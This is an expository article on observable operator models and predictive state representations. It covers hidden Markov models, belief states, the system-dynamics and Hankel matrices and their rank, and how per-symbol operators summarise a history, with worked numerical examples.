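# Predictive State Representations and Observable Operator Models: Summarising an Interaction History in a Finite-Dimensional State

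## Hidden Markov models and the problem of summarising a history

Observable operator models (OOMs) and predictive state representations (PSRs) are closely related mathematical models of systems that produce observations one after another, such as a sensor, a stream of text or a game that responds to each move. Both compute the probability of future observations from what has happened so far. Herbert Jaeger developed OOMs in the late 1990s for systems that only emit symbols. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced PSRs in 2001 for systems that also respond to actions. Both grew out of an older tool, the hidden Markov model, and both address a problem that any sequence predictor faces, which is how to summarise a history that keeps growing.

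When a program predicts a sequence one symbol at a time, its *history* is the sequence of observations so far or, if the program also acts, of action-observation pairs. The history grows at every step, so storing all of it soon becomes impractical, and most of it is probably useless. The program needs a *state*, a summary of the history that keeps everything useful for prediction and that can be updated from each new symbol without going back to the old ones.

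A summary of a history is a *sufficient statistic* if it loses no information about the future. Let a *test* be a possible future sequence of observations, along with a sequence of actions if the system has them, and let its *prediction* be the probability of those observations, given the history, if the agent takes those actions. A summary is then sufficient if any two histories with the same summary give the same prediction for every test. The full history is always a sufficient statistic, so the aim is to find a smaller one.

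Although there are infinitely many tests, checking predictions of the next observation is enough if the summary is updated by a fixed rule. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, consider any summary $Z$ that an agent updates by $Z_{t+1} = \phi(Z_t, Y_{t+1}, A_t)$, where $Y$ is the new observation and $A$ the last action. If such a summary predicts the next observation as well as the history does, it also predicts its own next value as well as the history does. The probabilities of longer tests can then be found by multiplying one-step probabilities. For example, the probability of seeing $o_1$ and then $o_2$ is the probability of $o_1$ given the current summary times the probability of $o_2$ given the updated one.

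A fixed rule computes each summary from the previous one and the new symbol, so a summary may need to keep information that does not help predict the next symbol. Suppose a source tosses a fair coin twice and then repeats the first result. After the first toss, a blank summary is enough to give the correct probability of one half for heads on the second toss. But the third symbol depends on the first result, which cannot be recovered from a blank summary.

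### A window of recent symbols

The simplest candidate for a state is the last $k$ symbols. A *k-order Markov model* assumes that, given the last $k$ observations (or action-observation pairs), earlier ones make no difference to the next observation. The state is easy to update by adding the newest symbol and dropping the oldest, and the model is easy to learn by counting what followed each window in the data. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, practitioners call this frame stacking.

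One drawback of keeping only a window of the last $k$ steps is the number of possible windows. Singh, James and Rudary point out in *Predictive State Representations* that a system with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations has $(|A||O|)^k$ of them, which is more than a million for two actions, two observations and a window of ten steps. The more serious drawback is that an event may still matter after it has dropped out of the window, however long the window is.

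The *even process* is a standard example. It emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that after the first 1 of a pair it must emit a second, so blocks of 1s between 0s have even length. Suppose the last four symbols are all 1s. If a 0 came just before them, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the block is five long, the next symbol must be 1. A four-symbol window is the same in both cases, and a longer window has the same problem when it contains only 1s.

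The same thing happens in systems with actions, as Littman, Sutton and Singh show with the float/reset problem in *Predictive Representations of State*. Five positions stand in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, or leaves it where it is if the move would run off the end. The action "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The observation is always 0, except that a reset from the rightmost position gives a 1. The probability that a reset will give a 1 depends on the number of floats since the last reset. It is 1 after none, 0.5 after one or two, 0.375 after three or four, and 0.3125 after five or six, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 without ever reaching it. If a window of the last $k$ steps contains only floats, it does not show whether there have been $k$ floats since the last reset or $k+2$.

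For the even process, a window does not lose much on average. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* measured the extra uncertainty per symbol from using only the statistics of blocks of length $L$, and fitted it by $0.388 \times 2^{-0.501L}$ bits, so two more symbols roughly halve it. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) likewise finds that this excess is a sum of decaying exponentials, which vanishes only in the limit. All of the loss occurs when the window contains only 1s, since a single 0 settles the parity.

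The even process is not an unusual case. *Many Roads to Synchrony* (2010) enumerated 1,132,613 six-state machines that emit two symbols and found that 98 per cent of them are not Markov of any finite order. The survey covered only small machines whose permitted transitions are all equally likely, so it does not estimate how often this happens in nature. The paper also notes that an observer usually works out the machine's state exponentially fast, so a long window of recent symbols may be a good approximation, though it is rarely exact.

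### Hidden states and beliefs

For the even process, it would be enough to know whether the current block of 1s has even length so far, instead of remembering the window. The sequence does not show this directly, but a hidden state that behaves the same way drives the sequence.

In a *hidden Markov model* (HMM), an unseen state moves at random among finitely many values, with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and at each step the model emits an observation whose probability depends on the state. The even process needs two hidden states, "block complete" and "block incomplete", if the emitted symbol may depend on the move as well as on the state. From "block complete", the model either emits a 0 and stays or emits a 1 and moves to "block incomplete". From there it emits a 1 and moves back.

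A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an HMM with actions that affect the transitions and observations. POMDPs used for control also include rewards. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces them with the example of a robot in an office building. The robot's wheels sometimes slip and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, so it has to work out where it is from its past actions and observations.

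The robot cannot store its position, because it does not know it. It can store the probability of each position given the history. This list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, is the *belief state*, written $b$. Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ takes the system from $s$ to $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$ the probability of observing $o$ once it has arrived in $s'$. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief after action $a$ and observation $o$:

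$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely $o$ was in that state. The denominator sums the numerators over all $s'$, so the new beliefs add up to one. It is also the probability the model gave to $o$ before $o$ was observed.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, of which the third is a goal and the other three look alike. Moves east or west succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the robot in place. The robot starts on one of the three look-alike squares, each with probability one third. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares is (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). A robot that started on the second square would probably have reached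 the goal, and the 0.45 on that square comes entirely from the possibility that the robot started on the first. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The robot is now probably against the east wall, although it has observed only that it is not at the goal.

The belief state is a sufficient statistic because the past can affect the future only through the present hidden state. For any test $t$ and history $h$,

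$$\Pr(t \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\,\Pr(t \mid s),$$

which is a weighted average of what the test's probability would be from each hidden state, with the beliefs as weights. The history enters only through $b$. The formula is also linear in $b$, and both OOMs and PSRs rest on that.

Computing the belief state requires already having the model, so according to Sinha and Mahajan it is of no use to a learner that does not know the dynamics. Littman and colleagues add that procedures for estimating the hidden structure from data tend to get stuck in poor solutions, because at the start nothing in the data distinguishes one hidden state from another.

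### A two-state example

A small HMM from Jaeger (2000), *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, shows all of this with numbers. It has two hidden states and two symbols, $a$ and $b$.

| | moves to state 1 | moves to state 2 | emits $a$ | emits $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| from state 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

The chain starts in state 1 with probability 2/3 and in state 2 with probability 1/3. At each step it first emits a symbol from its current state and then moves. The probabilities of the first symbol are

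$$P(a) = \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac15 = \tfrac25, \qquad P(b) = \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac45 = \tfrac35.$$

Suppose the first symbol is $b$. This has probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac{4}{15} = \tfrac35$, where the first term comes from state 1 and the second from state 2. The chain was therefore in state 1 with probability $\tfrac59$ and in state 2 with probability $\tfrac49$ when it emitted the $b$. After its next transition, it is in state 1 with probability $\tfrac59\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac49\cdot 1 = \tfrac{7}{12}$ and in state 2 with probability $\tfrac59\cdot\tfrac34 = \tfrac{5}{12}$.

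The belief after $b$ is therefore (7/12, 5/12), a distribution over the state from which the chain will emit its *second* symbol. Authors differ on whether the system emits before or after it moves. In the POMDP formula above, it moves first and then emits from the state it lands in. With that order, the same table would give $P(b) = 0.65$ for the first symbol and a belief of (5/13, 8/13) after it.

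In Jaeger's order, the probability of an $a$ after a first $b$ is $\tfrac{7}{12}\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac{5}{12}\cdot\tfrac15 = \tfrac38$. If the first symbol is $a$ instead, the belief is (3/8, 5/8) and the probability of another $a$ is 5/16. The full belief is necessary here because state 1 is the more probable state both at the start and after $b$, yet the probability of $a$ is 0.4 at the start and 0.375 after $b$. A predictor that kept only the most probable state could not distinguish the two cases.

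Since the two beliefs add up to one, a single number carries everything: the ratio $r$ of the first to the second. Working through the update gives

$$r \to \tfrac13 + \tfrac{8}{15r}\ \text{ after } a, \qquad r \to \tfrac13 + \tfrac{32}{15r}\ \text{ after } b.$$

Starting from $r = 2$, a $b$ gives $7/5$, as it should. Both rules send different values of $r$ to different values, and different values of $r$ always give different probabilities for the next symbol. So no finite window gives exact predictions for this process either, whereas the single number $r$, updated by a one-line rule, does. If two histories differ in their first symbol and agree from then on, their predictions approach each other but never become equal. The probability of an $a$ differs by 0.063 right after the first symbol, by 0.044 after a shared $b$, and by 0.039 after a second.

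### Rank

The concept of *rank* from linear algebra explains how this is possible. The rank of a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, is the smallest number of its rows from which one can build all the others by multiplying rows by constants, which may be negative, and adding the results. Counting columns instead of rows gives the same number.

For an example, take a source from *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* with three hidden states, A, B and C. From A or C it emits a 0 and goes to A or B with equal probability. From B it either emits a 0 and stays or emits a 1 and goes to C, again with equal probability. An observer who sees a 1 knows that the state is now C. Each 0 after that leaves the observer unsure between A and B, and the update rule gives a simple pattern for what to believe:

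| 0s since the last 1 | belief in A | belief in B | probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| $n$ | $1/(n+1)$ | $n/(n+1)$ | $n/(2n+2)$ |

The third row is $-\tfrac12$ times the first plus $\tfrac32$ times the second. Every later row is also a linear combination of the first two, so the rank is 2, even though the table is infinite and no two rows are alike. Two numbers and a rule for updating them are therefore enough to summarise the history, whereas giving each distinct situation its own label would require infinitely many labels.

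Singh and colleagues explain intuitively that some systems that no finite window of history can summarise still have a small exact model because a matrix of finite rank can have infinitely many different rows. They apply the idea to a much larger table, the system-dynamics matrix, which has a row for every history and a column for every test. This raises the question of when a finite vector can replace the whole history. The belief state of an HMM with finitely many states is always such a vector, but it is not obvious that a system must have such hidden states for a short vector to be enough.

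The other question is whether a finite vector needs only a finite amount of memory, in bits. Its entries are real numbers, which may need any number of digits. In the table above, the belief $n/(n+1)$ records exactly how many 0s have occurred, and $n$ has no upper limit, so even a vector with two entries can store a great deal of information.

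## The matrix of histories and futures, and its rank

Singh and colleagues introduced the *system-dynamics matrix* in 2004. It has a row for each history and a column for each test, and each entry is the prediction for that test after that history. If the matrix has finite rank, a short vector can replace the whole history.

### Building the matrix

Suppose a system has a finite set of actions $A$ and a finite set of observations $O$, and let $p(t)$ be the prediction of the test $t = a_1o_1\cdots a_ko_k$ before any interaction. There are infinitely many tests, but we can list them, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, so their predictions form an infinite row of numbers. With two actions and two observations, the row starts with the predictions of the 4 one-step tests, followed by those of the 16 two-step tests and the 64 three-step tests.

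These numbers constrain one another. For any fixed sequence of actions, the predictions of all tests with those actions sum to one, because some sequence of observations must occur. For every action $a$, $p(t) = \sum_o p(tao)$, so the agent's next action cannot change the probability of earlier observations.

In a system with actions, "the probability of the observations if the agent takes those actions" needs a careful definition. Thon and Jaeger (2015), in *Links Between Multiplicity Automata, Observable Operator Models and Predictive State Representations*, build it up one step at a time:

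$$p(a_1o_1\cdots a_ko_k) = \Pr(o_1\mid a_1)\,\Pr(o_2\mid a_1o_1a_2)\cdots\Pr(o_k\mid a_1o_1\cdots a_k)$$

This can differ from how often the observations occur in runs where the agent happened to take those actions. Suppose the first action tosses a fair coin, and the agent then presses a left button after heads and a right button after tails. Every run with the actions "toss, left" contains heads, but the coin would land heads only half the time if the agent had chosen those actions in advance. The probability of a whole run is $p$ times a factor for the agent's choices. Dividing by that factor gives $p$, which depends only on the system.

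To get the row for a history $h$, treat $h$ as a test that has already succeeded:

$$p(t\mid h) = \frac{p(ht)}{p(h)}$$

Here $ht$ is the test consisting of $h$ followed by $t$. Talvitie and Singh (2014), in *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model*, include only histories that can occur, since the formula is undefined when $p(h)=0$. The top row, for the empty history, is the original list of predictions.

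Both $p(ht)$ and $p(h)$ are entries of the top row, so that row determines the whole matrix. The other rows add no information, but each gives the probabilities of futures after a different history, which lets us compare histories.

### The system and its models

Singh and colleagues regard the matrix as the system itself, not as a model of it. Every system with discrete time steps and finitely many actions and observations has such a matrix. Its construction does not assume hidden states, a limit on how far back the past matters, or statistics that stay the same over time. If two systems have the same matrix, no experiment on their inputs and outputs can tell them apart, even if their internal workings differ.

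Singh and colleagues define a *model* as anything that can generate the matrix exactly. A model usually has a state that is a sufficient statistic, a starting value for that state, and parameters with a rule for updating the state. Many models can generate the same matrix. For example, hidden states A and C behave identically in the earlier source with states A, B and C, so a two-state HMM that merges them generates the same matrix as the three-state original.

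The rank of the matrix is therefore a property of the system, unlike the number of hidden states, which is a property of the model. Singh and colleagues call this rank the system's *linear dimension*. If the rank is $k$, there are $k$ histories such that the predictions after any other history are weighted sums of the predictions after these $k$, with the same weights for every test. There are also $k$ tests from whose predictions one can compute all the others, and PSRs use the predictions for these *core tests* as their state.

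A state may need fewer numbers if the formulas that turn them into predictions can be nonlinear. Thon and Jaeger cite work on deterministic systems in which a nonlinear state is sometimes exponentially smaller than the smallest linear one.

### Two upper bounds on the rank

The rank of a matrix cannot exceed the number of its distinct rows. In an $n$-th order Markov model, two histories with the same last $n$ steps have the same row. The linear dimension is therefore at most $(|A||O|)^n$, the number of possible sequences of $n$ steps.

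The bound can be very loose because it is based on the number of rows and not on the relations between them. A fair coin is a Markov model of every order, but all its rows are the same, so its linear dimension is 1.

A POMDP needs a different argument because it can have infinitely many belief states and therefore infinitely many distinct rows. Let the POMDP have $k$ hidden states $s_1,\dots,s_k$, and let $U$ be the table with $k$ rows and infinitely many columns whose entry in row $i$ and column $t$ is $p(t\mid s_i)$, the prediction of test $t$ if the system is certainly in state $s_i$. This definition doesn't require any history to make the agent that certain. Let $B$ be the table with $k$ columns and a row for each history $h$, containing the belief state $b(h)$.

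With $D$ for the system-dynamics matrix, the belief-state formula $\Pr(t\mid h)=\sum_s b(s)\Pr(t\mid s)$ becomes

$$D = BU.$$

Every row of $D$ is then a weighted sum of the $k$ rows of $U$, so the rank of $D$ is at most $k$. An HMM is a POMDP with only one action, so the same bound applies to it. As Talvitie and Singh put it, the linear dimension is therefore a lower bound on the number of hidden states a POMDP needs. The three-state source above has linear dimension 2, because the rows of $U$ for A and C are equal.

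The float/reset system shows how a finite rank can go with infinitely many different rows. Suppose the system starts in the rightmost of its five positions, and let $q_n$ be the probability that a reset gives a 1 after $n$ floats. Take the histories "no floats", "one float", "two floats" as rows, and as columns the tests "float $m$ times, then reset and see a 1". The entry for $n$ floats in the past and $m$ in the future is $q_{n+m}$:

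$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5&0.375&0.375&\cdots\\0.5&0.5&0.375&0.375&0.3125&\cdots\\0.5&0.375&0.375&0.3125&0.3125&\cdots\\\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\end{pmatrix}$$

No two rows are equal, however far down one goes, because $q_n$ keeps falling. But a POMDP with five hidden states describes the system, so the rank is at most 5. If $R_n$ is the row for $n$ floats, the relation is

$$R_{n+5} = R_{n+4} + \tfrac34 R_{n+3} - \tfrac34 R_{n+2} - \tfrac1{16}R_{n+1} + \tfrac1{16}R_n.$$

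In the first column, for instance, $0.375 + 0.28125 - 0.375 - 0.03125 + 0.0625 = 0.3125$, which is $q_5$. The first five rows are linearly independent, so the linear dimension is exactly 5.

### The Hankel matrix and a worked example

The float/reset table is a *Hankel matrix*, meaning that the entries along each diagonal from lower left to upper right are equal. The generalised version for sequences of symbols has the joint probability $p(ht)$ in row $h$ and column $t$, so each entry depends only on the combined sequence $ht$. For example, $p(aba)$ appears in row $a$, column $ba$ and in row $ab$, column $a$.

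Multiplying each row of the system-dynamics matrix by $p(h)$ gives this joint matrix. Multiplying a row by a nonzero number leaves the rank unchanged, and a history that cannot occur only adds a row of zeros, so the two matrices have the same rank. The joint matrix is often easier to calculate with because it needs no division.

Here are nine entries of the Hankel matrix of Jaeger's two-state HMM, in which the empty test always succeeds:

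| history | empty test | $a$ | $aa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| $a$ | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.045625 |
| $b$ | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.073125 |

The first column holds the probability of each history. The entry 0.225, the probability of a $b$ followed by an $a$, is 0.6 times the 3/8 found earlier.

The table factors in the same way as $D$ did. On the left, each row now gives the probability of seeing that history *and* ending in state 1 or state 2. On the right, each row gives the probabilities of the three tests from one of the states:

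$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.125\\0.4&0.125&0.045625\\0.6&0.225&0.073125\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3\\0.15&0.25\\0.35&0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.1375\\1&0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for $a$ followed by $aa$, for example, is $0.15\times0.1375 + 0.25\times0.1 = 0.045625$.

A square matrix has determinant 0 exactly when one of its rows is a weighted sum of the others. The determinant of the 3×3 table is 0, while the 2×2 block in its upper left corner has determinant $1\times0.125-0.4\times0.4=-0.035$. The first two rows are therefore independent, and the third is $\tfrac37$ of their sum. For example, the first column gives $\tfrac37(1+0.4)=0.6$.

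The determinant is zero here because the chain has only two hidden states. It would also be zero for any stationary process, whose statistics do not change over time, because the empty-history row would equal the sum of the rows for $a$ and $b$. But this chain is not stationary. Its probabilities change from 2/3 and 1/3 at the start to 1/2 and 1/2 one step later, and its rows for $a$ and $b$ add up to (1, 0.35, 0.11875), which is not the empty-history row.

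The same weights hold in every column of the infinite matrix. Dividing by the probabilities of the histories gives, for any test $t$,

$$p(t\mid b) = \tfrac57\,p(t) + \tfrac27\,p(t\mid a).$$

For the test $a$, this is $\tfrac57\times\tfrac25+\tfrac27\times\tfrac5{16}=\tfrac38$, as before. Longer histories produce infinitely many new rows, but each is again a weighted sum of the top row and the row for $a$.

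A relation between rows also continues to hold if one adds the same symbol to the end of every history in it, because the entry for history $hz$ and test $t$ equals the entry for history $h$ and test $zt$. For example, $\text{row}(b)=\tfrac37(\text{row}(\text{empty})+\text{row}(a))$ implies $\text{row}(ba)=\tfrac37(\text{row}(a)+\text{row}(aa))$, and indeed $\tfrac37(0.4+0.125)=0.225$. Finite rank therefore gives a vector that is short and can be updated. Thon and Jaeger use the fact that relations are preserved in this way to prove that every finite-rank system has a finite-dimensional model. The maps that carry out the update are the *observable operators* of OOMs.

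### How much of the matrix one has to see

The rank is 2 because the factorisation limits it to at most 2 and the non-singular 2×2 block makes it at least 2. The zero determinant alone does not prove this. It shows only that three particular rows are dependent in three particular columns, so the full matrix could still have a higher rank.

Suppose a source tosses a fair coin ten times and then repeats the results in order. Every block of its Hankel matrix limited to histories and tests with a combined length of at most ten has rank 1, as for an ordinary fair coin. But after ten tosses, each of the 1,024 possible histories makes a different ten-symbol continuation certain. The rows for these histories are linearly independent, so the full matrix has rank at least 1,024.

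If the rank is known to be at most $d$, the block of histories and tests of length at most $d-1$ has the same rank as the whole matrix, as Schönhuth (2009) explains in *Equations for hidden Markov models*. The probabilities of all strings of length $2d-1$ then determine the entire process. For $d=2$ and two symbols, these are the probabilities of the eight three-symbol strings.

But the block grows quickly. With two symbols it has $2^d-1$ rows, or 1,023 for $d=10$. Anyone who already has a finite-dimensional model can avoid building it. Thon and Jaeger start from the model's initial state vector, apply the update for each symbol, and keep a new vector only if it is not a weighted sum of those already kept. The search checks at most $d|O|+1$ vectors, where $d$ is the dimension of the model. Repeating the search for the tests then gives the rank.

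### Separate discoveries of the same rank

Mathematicians reached this matrix several times by different routes. The earliest began when Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, asked how far the statistics of the output determine the hidden Markov chain behind it. Edgar Gilbert took up the question in 1959.

Gilbert studied chains in which the visible symbol is a fixed function of the hidden state. For each symbol $\epsilon$, Gilbert considered the probabilities of sequences in which $\epsilon$ stands between some past and some future, and found the size of the largest square block of these probabilities with a non-zero determinant. The sum of these sizes over all symbols is at most the number of hidden states. This is an early form of the rank bound for HMMs, with a separate count for each symbol. Fox and Rubin (1969), in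 *Functions of Processes with Markovian States--II*, call these counts ranks, a term Gilbert did not use, and credit the idea to Gilbert. They show that one can split each symbol of finite rank into countably many Markovian states, meaning that once the current state is known, the past gives no further information about the future.

Requiring finitely many hidden states is stronger than requiring countably many, and Alex Heller had found the exact condition for a finite hidden chain in 1965. As Traub (1971) summarises it in *An Ergodic Source Which Is not a Function of Any Finite Markov*, a certain space associated with the process must have finite dimension, and a certain cone in that space must have finitely many edges. In Schönhuth's modern version, the rows of the Hankel matrix span the space. The edges are processes whose sums with non-negative weights give every possible future, and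 one can think of them as the futures that start from each hidden state.

Finite rank is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a finite HMM to generate a process. *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition* (2020) attributes the difficulty of finding an HMM for a finite-rank process to the requirement that transition probabilities be non-negative.

Heller wrote in the language of homological algebra, which few probabilists knew, and Schönhuth thinks this is probably why later work on stochastic processes did not adopt his work. A few others did build on the result at the time. Arbib's *Realization of Stochastic Systems* (1967) extended it to machines that receive inputs, and Holland's *Some Properties of an Algebraic Representation of Stochastic Processes* (1968) worked out how properties such as Markov order and stationarity appear in Heller's algebra.

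The same matrix also arose in automata theory, from work that did not start from probability. In 1961 Marcel-Paul Schützenberger introduced what are now called *multiplicity automata* or *weighted automata*, which are finite-state machines with a number on each transition. To find the value of a word, one multiplies the numbers along each path that spells it and adds up the products.

For example, a machine with two states can count the $a$'s in a word. Both states loop on every symbol with weight 1, and an $a$ can also take the machine from the first state to the second with weight 1. Each $a$ in the word gives one path from the first state to the second, so the sum of the path weights is the count. The Hankel matrix entry in row $h$ and column $t$ is the number of $a$'s in $ht$, which is the number in $h$ plus the number in $t$. Every row is therefore the row for the empty word plus a constant,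 so the matrix has rank 2 even though it has infinitely many different rows.

The general theorem, usually credited to Jack Carlyle and Azaria Paz (1971) and to Michel Fliess (1974), is that a weighted automaton can compute a function on words exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank. The rank is the smallest number of states such an automaton can have. The weights may be negative, and neither the weights nor the function's values have to be probabilities. In *Spectral dimensionality reduction for HMMs*, Foster, Rodu and Ungar (2012) credit this line of work as the source of the matrices that update an HMM's state after each symbol.

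Meanwhile the identification question had become whether two given HMMs produce the same process. The three-state source and its merged two-state version are a simple example of two that do. In 1992 Hisashi Ito, Shun-ichi Amari and Kingo Kobayashi gave an algebraic criterion for this equivalence and an algorithm that decides it. They called the dimension of the process its "minimum effective degree of freedom". Singh and colleagues note that this number equals both their linear dimension for systems without actions and the dimension in Jaeger's theory of OOMs, which grew out of the equivalence problem.

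In 2015, Thon and Jaeger showed that OOMs, PSRs and the automata used for distributions over words are all the same algebraic object, consisting of a starting vector, one matrix for each symbol and a linear rule for reading off the result. They differ in the kind of function they compute.

| what the function describes | model with non-negative weights | more general model |
|---|---|---|
| a distribution over finite words | probabilistic finite automaton | stochastic multiplicity automaton |
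| a process that emits symbols for ever | HMM | OOM |
| a process that responds to actions | POMDP | PSR |

In each row, the model on the right can describe everything the one beside it can, and more. Thon and Jaeger say few people had noticed the connection because the scientific communities were separate. The unification is also useful in practice, since a learning method developed for one of these models can often be carried over to the others.

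These theorems concern exact descriptions, but a real source need not have finite rank. Thon and Jaeger say that infinite rank may be common in real-world examples. *On Quantum and Quantum-Inspired Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Filtering of Stochastic Volatility* (2025) studies models of how much prices fluctuate. It defines the rank of a process by its Hankel matrix but treats HMMs as approximations, so the true process need not have finite rank.

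## Observable operator models: one linear map for each observation

An *observable operator model* (OOM) summarises the history in a vector and has one matrix for each symbol, which updates the vector when that symbol appears. Jaeger derives OOMs from HMMs by rearranging the HMM's parameters into one matrix per symbol, then dropping the requirement that the matrices' entries be non-negative.

### One matrix per symbol

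An HMM has a transition matrix $M$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. For each symbol $a$, Jaeger writes the probabilities of emitting $a$ from the various states down the diagonal of a matrix $O_a$ that is zero elsewhere. The product

$$T_a = M^{\mathsf T} O_a$$

combines the two, where $M^{\mathsf T}$ is $M$ with its rows and columns swapped. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a chain in state $j$ emits $a$ and then moves to state $i$. For the two-state HMM used above,

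$$T_a=\begin{pmatrix}1/8&1/5\\3/8&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_b=\begin{pmatrix}1/8&4/5\\3/8&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 3/8 in both matrices is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34$, because state 1 emits either symbol with probability 1/2 and then moves to state 2 with probability 3/4. The two matrices still determine the transition and emission probabilities, because they add up to $M^{\mathsf T}$ and the column sums of $T_a$ are the probabilities of emitting $a$ from each state, 1/2 and 1/5.

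Let $w_0$ be the column of starting probabilities, here $(2/3, 1/3)$. Then $T_a w_0$ lists, for each state, the probability that the chain first emits $a$ and then lands in that state. The sum of its entries is $P(a)$. Applying the matrix for the second symbol extends the calculation by one step, and so on, which gives

$$P(a_0a_1\cdots a_k)=\mathbf 1\,T_{a_k}\cdots T_{a_1}T_{a_0}\,w_0,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a row of ones that adds up the entries. The matrices stand in reverse order because the first symbol's matrix acts first. This is the *forward algorithm*, the standard way to compute sequence probabilities in an HMM, in matrix form.

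To predict the first symbol of the example, apply both matrices to $w_0$:

$$T_aw_0=\begin{pmatrix}3/20\\1/4\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_bw_0=\begin{pmatrix}7/20\\1/4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sums of the entries are 2/5 and 3/5, the probabilities of $a$ and $b$. Suppose $b$ appears. Dividing its vector by 3/5 gives the new state $w_1=(7/12,5/12)$, the belief that Bayes' rule gave earlier. The second step repeats this from $w_1$:

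$$T_aw_1=\begin{pmatrix}5/32\\7/32\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_bw_1=\begin{pmatrix}13/32\\7/32\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $a$ has probability 3/8 and $b$ has probability 5/8. If $a$ appears, the state becomes $w_2=(5/12,7/12)$. Jaeger (1997), in *Observable Operator Processes and Conditioned Continuation Representations*, explains the division by noting that the sum of the entries represents a probability. Once the symbol has appeared, its probability is 1, so the sum must again be 1.

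A predictor does not need to apply every matrix at every step, because the column sums $\mathbf 1T_a=(1/2,1/5)$ and $\mathbf 1T_b=(1/2,4/5)$ are fixed. The probability of $a$ from a state $w=(x,y)$ is $x/2+y/5$. Longer tests have fixed rows too, and the row for a set of tests of the same length is the sum of their rows. The row for "$a$ then $b$" is $(0.3625, 0.1)$ and the row for "$b$ then $a$" is $(0.1375, 0.4)$. They add up to $(0.5,0.5)$, so the next two symbols differ with probability one half from any state.

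The same procedure can generate sequences by drawing each symbol at random with the probabilities just computed. Jaeger (1998) notes in *A short introduction to observable operator models of stochastic processes* that an OOM needs one random choice per step, while an HMM needs two, one for the symbol and one for the hidden state transition.

Observable operator models get their name from Jaeger's idea of representing each observed symbol by its own operator, so that a sequence of observations becomes a sequence of operators. The usual view of a random system is a sequence of states produced by applying a single operator repeatedly. Mathematicians had long studied random sequences of operators, but Jaeger added the idea that the operator itself determines the probability of choosing it. According to *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026), control theorists had already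 developed much of the mathematics as the "quasi-realization problem", and OOMs are now a standard tool for learning HMMs and POMDPs from limited data.

### Dropping the demand for non-negative entries

An $m$-dimensional OOM consists of a vector $w_0$ with $m$ entries and an $m\times m$ matrix $\tau_a$ for each symbol $a$. These matrices are its observable operators. Jaeger's definition has three conditions:

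1. The entries of $w_0$ add up to 1.
2. Each column of $\mu=\sum_a\tau_a$ adds up to 1.
3. For every sequence, $\mathbf 1\,\tau_{a_k}\cdots\tau_{a_0}w_0\ge 0$.

The expression in condition 3 is the probability of the sequence, exactly as for an HMM. The first two conditions make the probabilities add up. Write $\tau_h$ for the product of the matrices for a history $h$. By condition 2, multiplying a vector by $\mu$ does not change the sum of its entries, so

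$$\sum_b P(hb)=\mathbf 1\,\mu\,\tau_hw_0=\mathbf 1\,\tau_hw_0=P(h).$$

Together with condition 1, this implies that the probabilities of all sequences of a given length sum to one. Condition 3 rules out negative probabilities, but it must hold for infinitely many sequences, and Thon and Jaeger report that no algorithm can decide for every candidate model whether it does.

The matrices of an HMM meet all three conditions, so every HMM is an OOM. But an OOM may have negative entries in its matrices and state, and then the state is not a list of beliefs.

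If $\mu w_0=w_0$, the process is stationary. The two-state example is not stationary, but the same matrices with the starting vector $(4/7,3/7)$ give a stationary process. Jaeger's 1997 definition required every OOM to be stationary, and the 2000 definition dropped this requirement.

### Starting from the process instead of the HMM

Jaeger also constructs OOMs without assuming an HMM. Let $g_h$ be the function that maps each test $t$ to its prediction $p(t\mid h)$ after history $h$, or to zero if $h$ cannot occur. Each $g_h$ is a row of the system-dynamics matrix. The finite weighted sums of these functions form a vector space whose dimension is the rank of the matrix.

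For each symbol $a$, define an operator $\tilde\tau_a$ on this space by

$$(\tilde\tau_a g)(t)=g(at).$$

The new function's value at $t$ is the old function's value at $a$ followed by $t$. If we apply this to the function of a history, we get

$$(\tilde\tau_ag_h)(t)=p(at\mid h)=p(a\mid h)\,p(t\mid ha),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde\tau_ag_h=p(a\mid h)\,g_{ha}.$$

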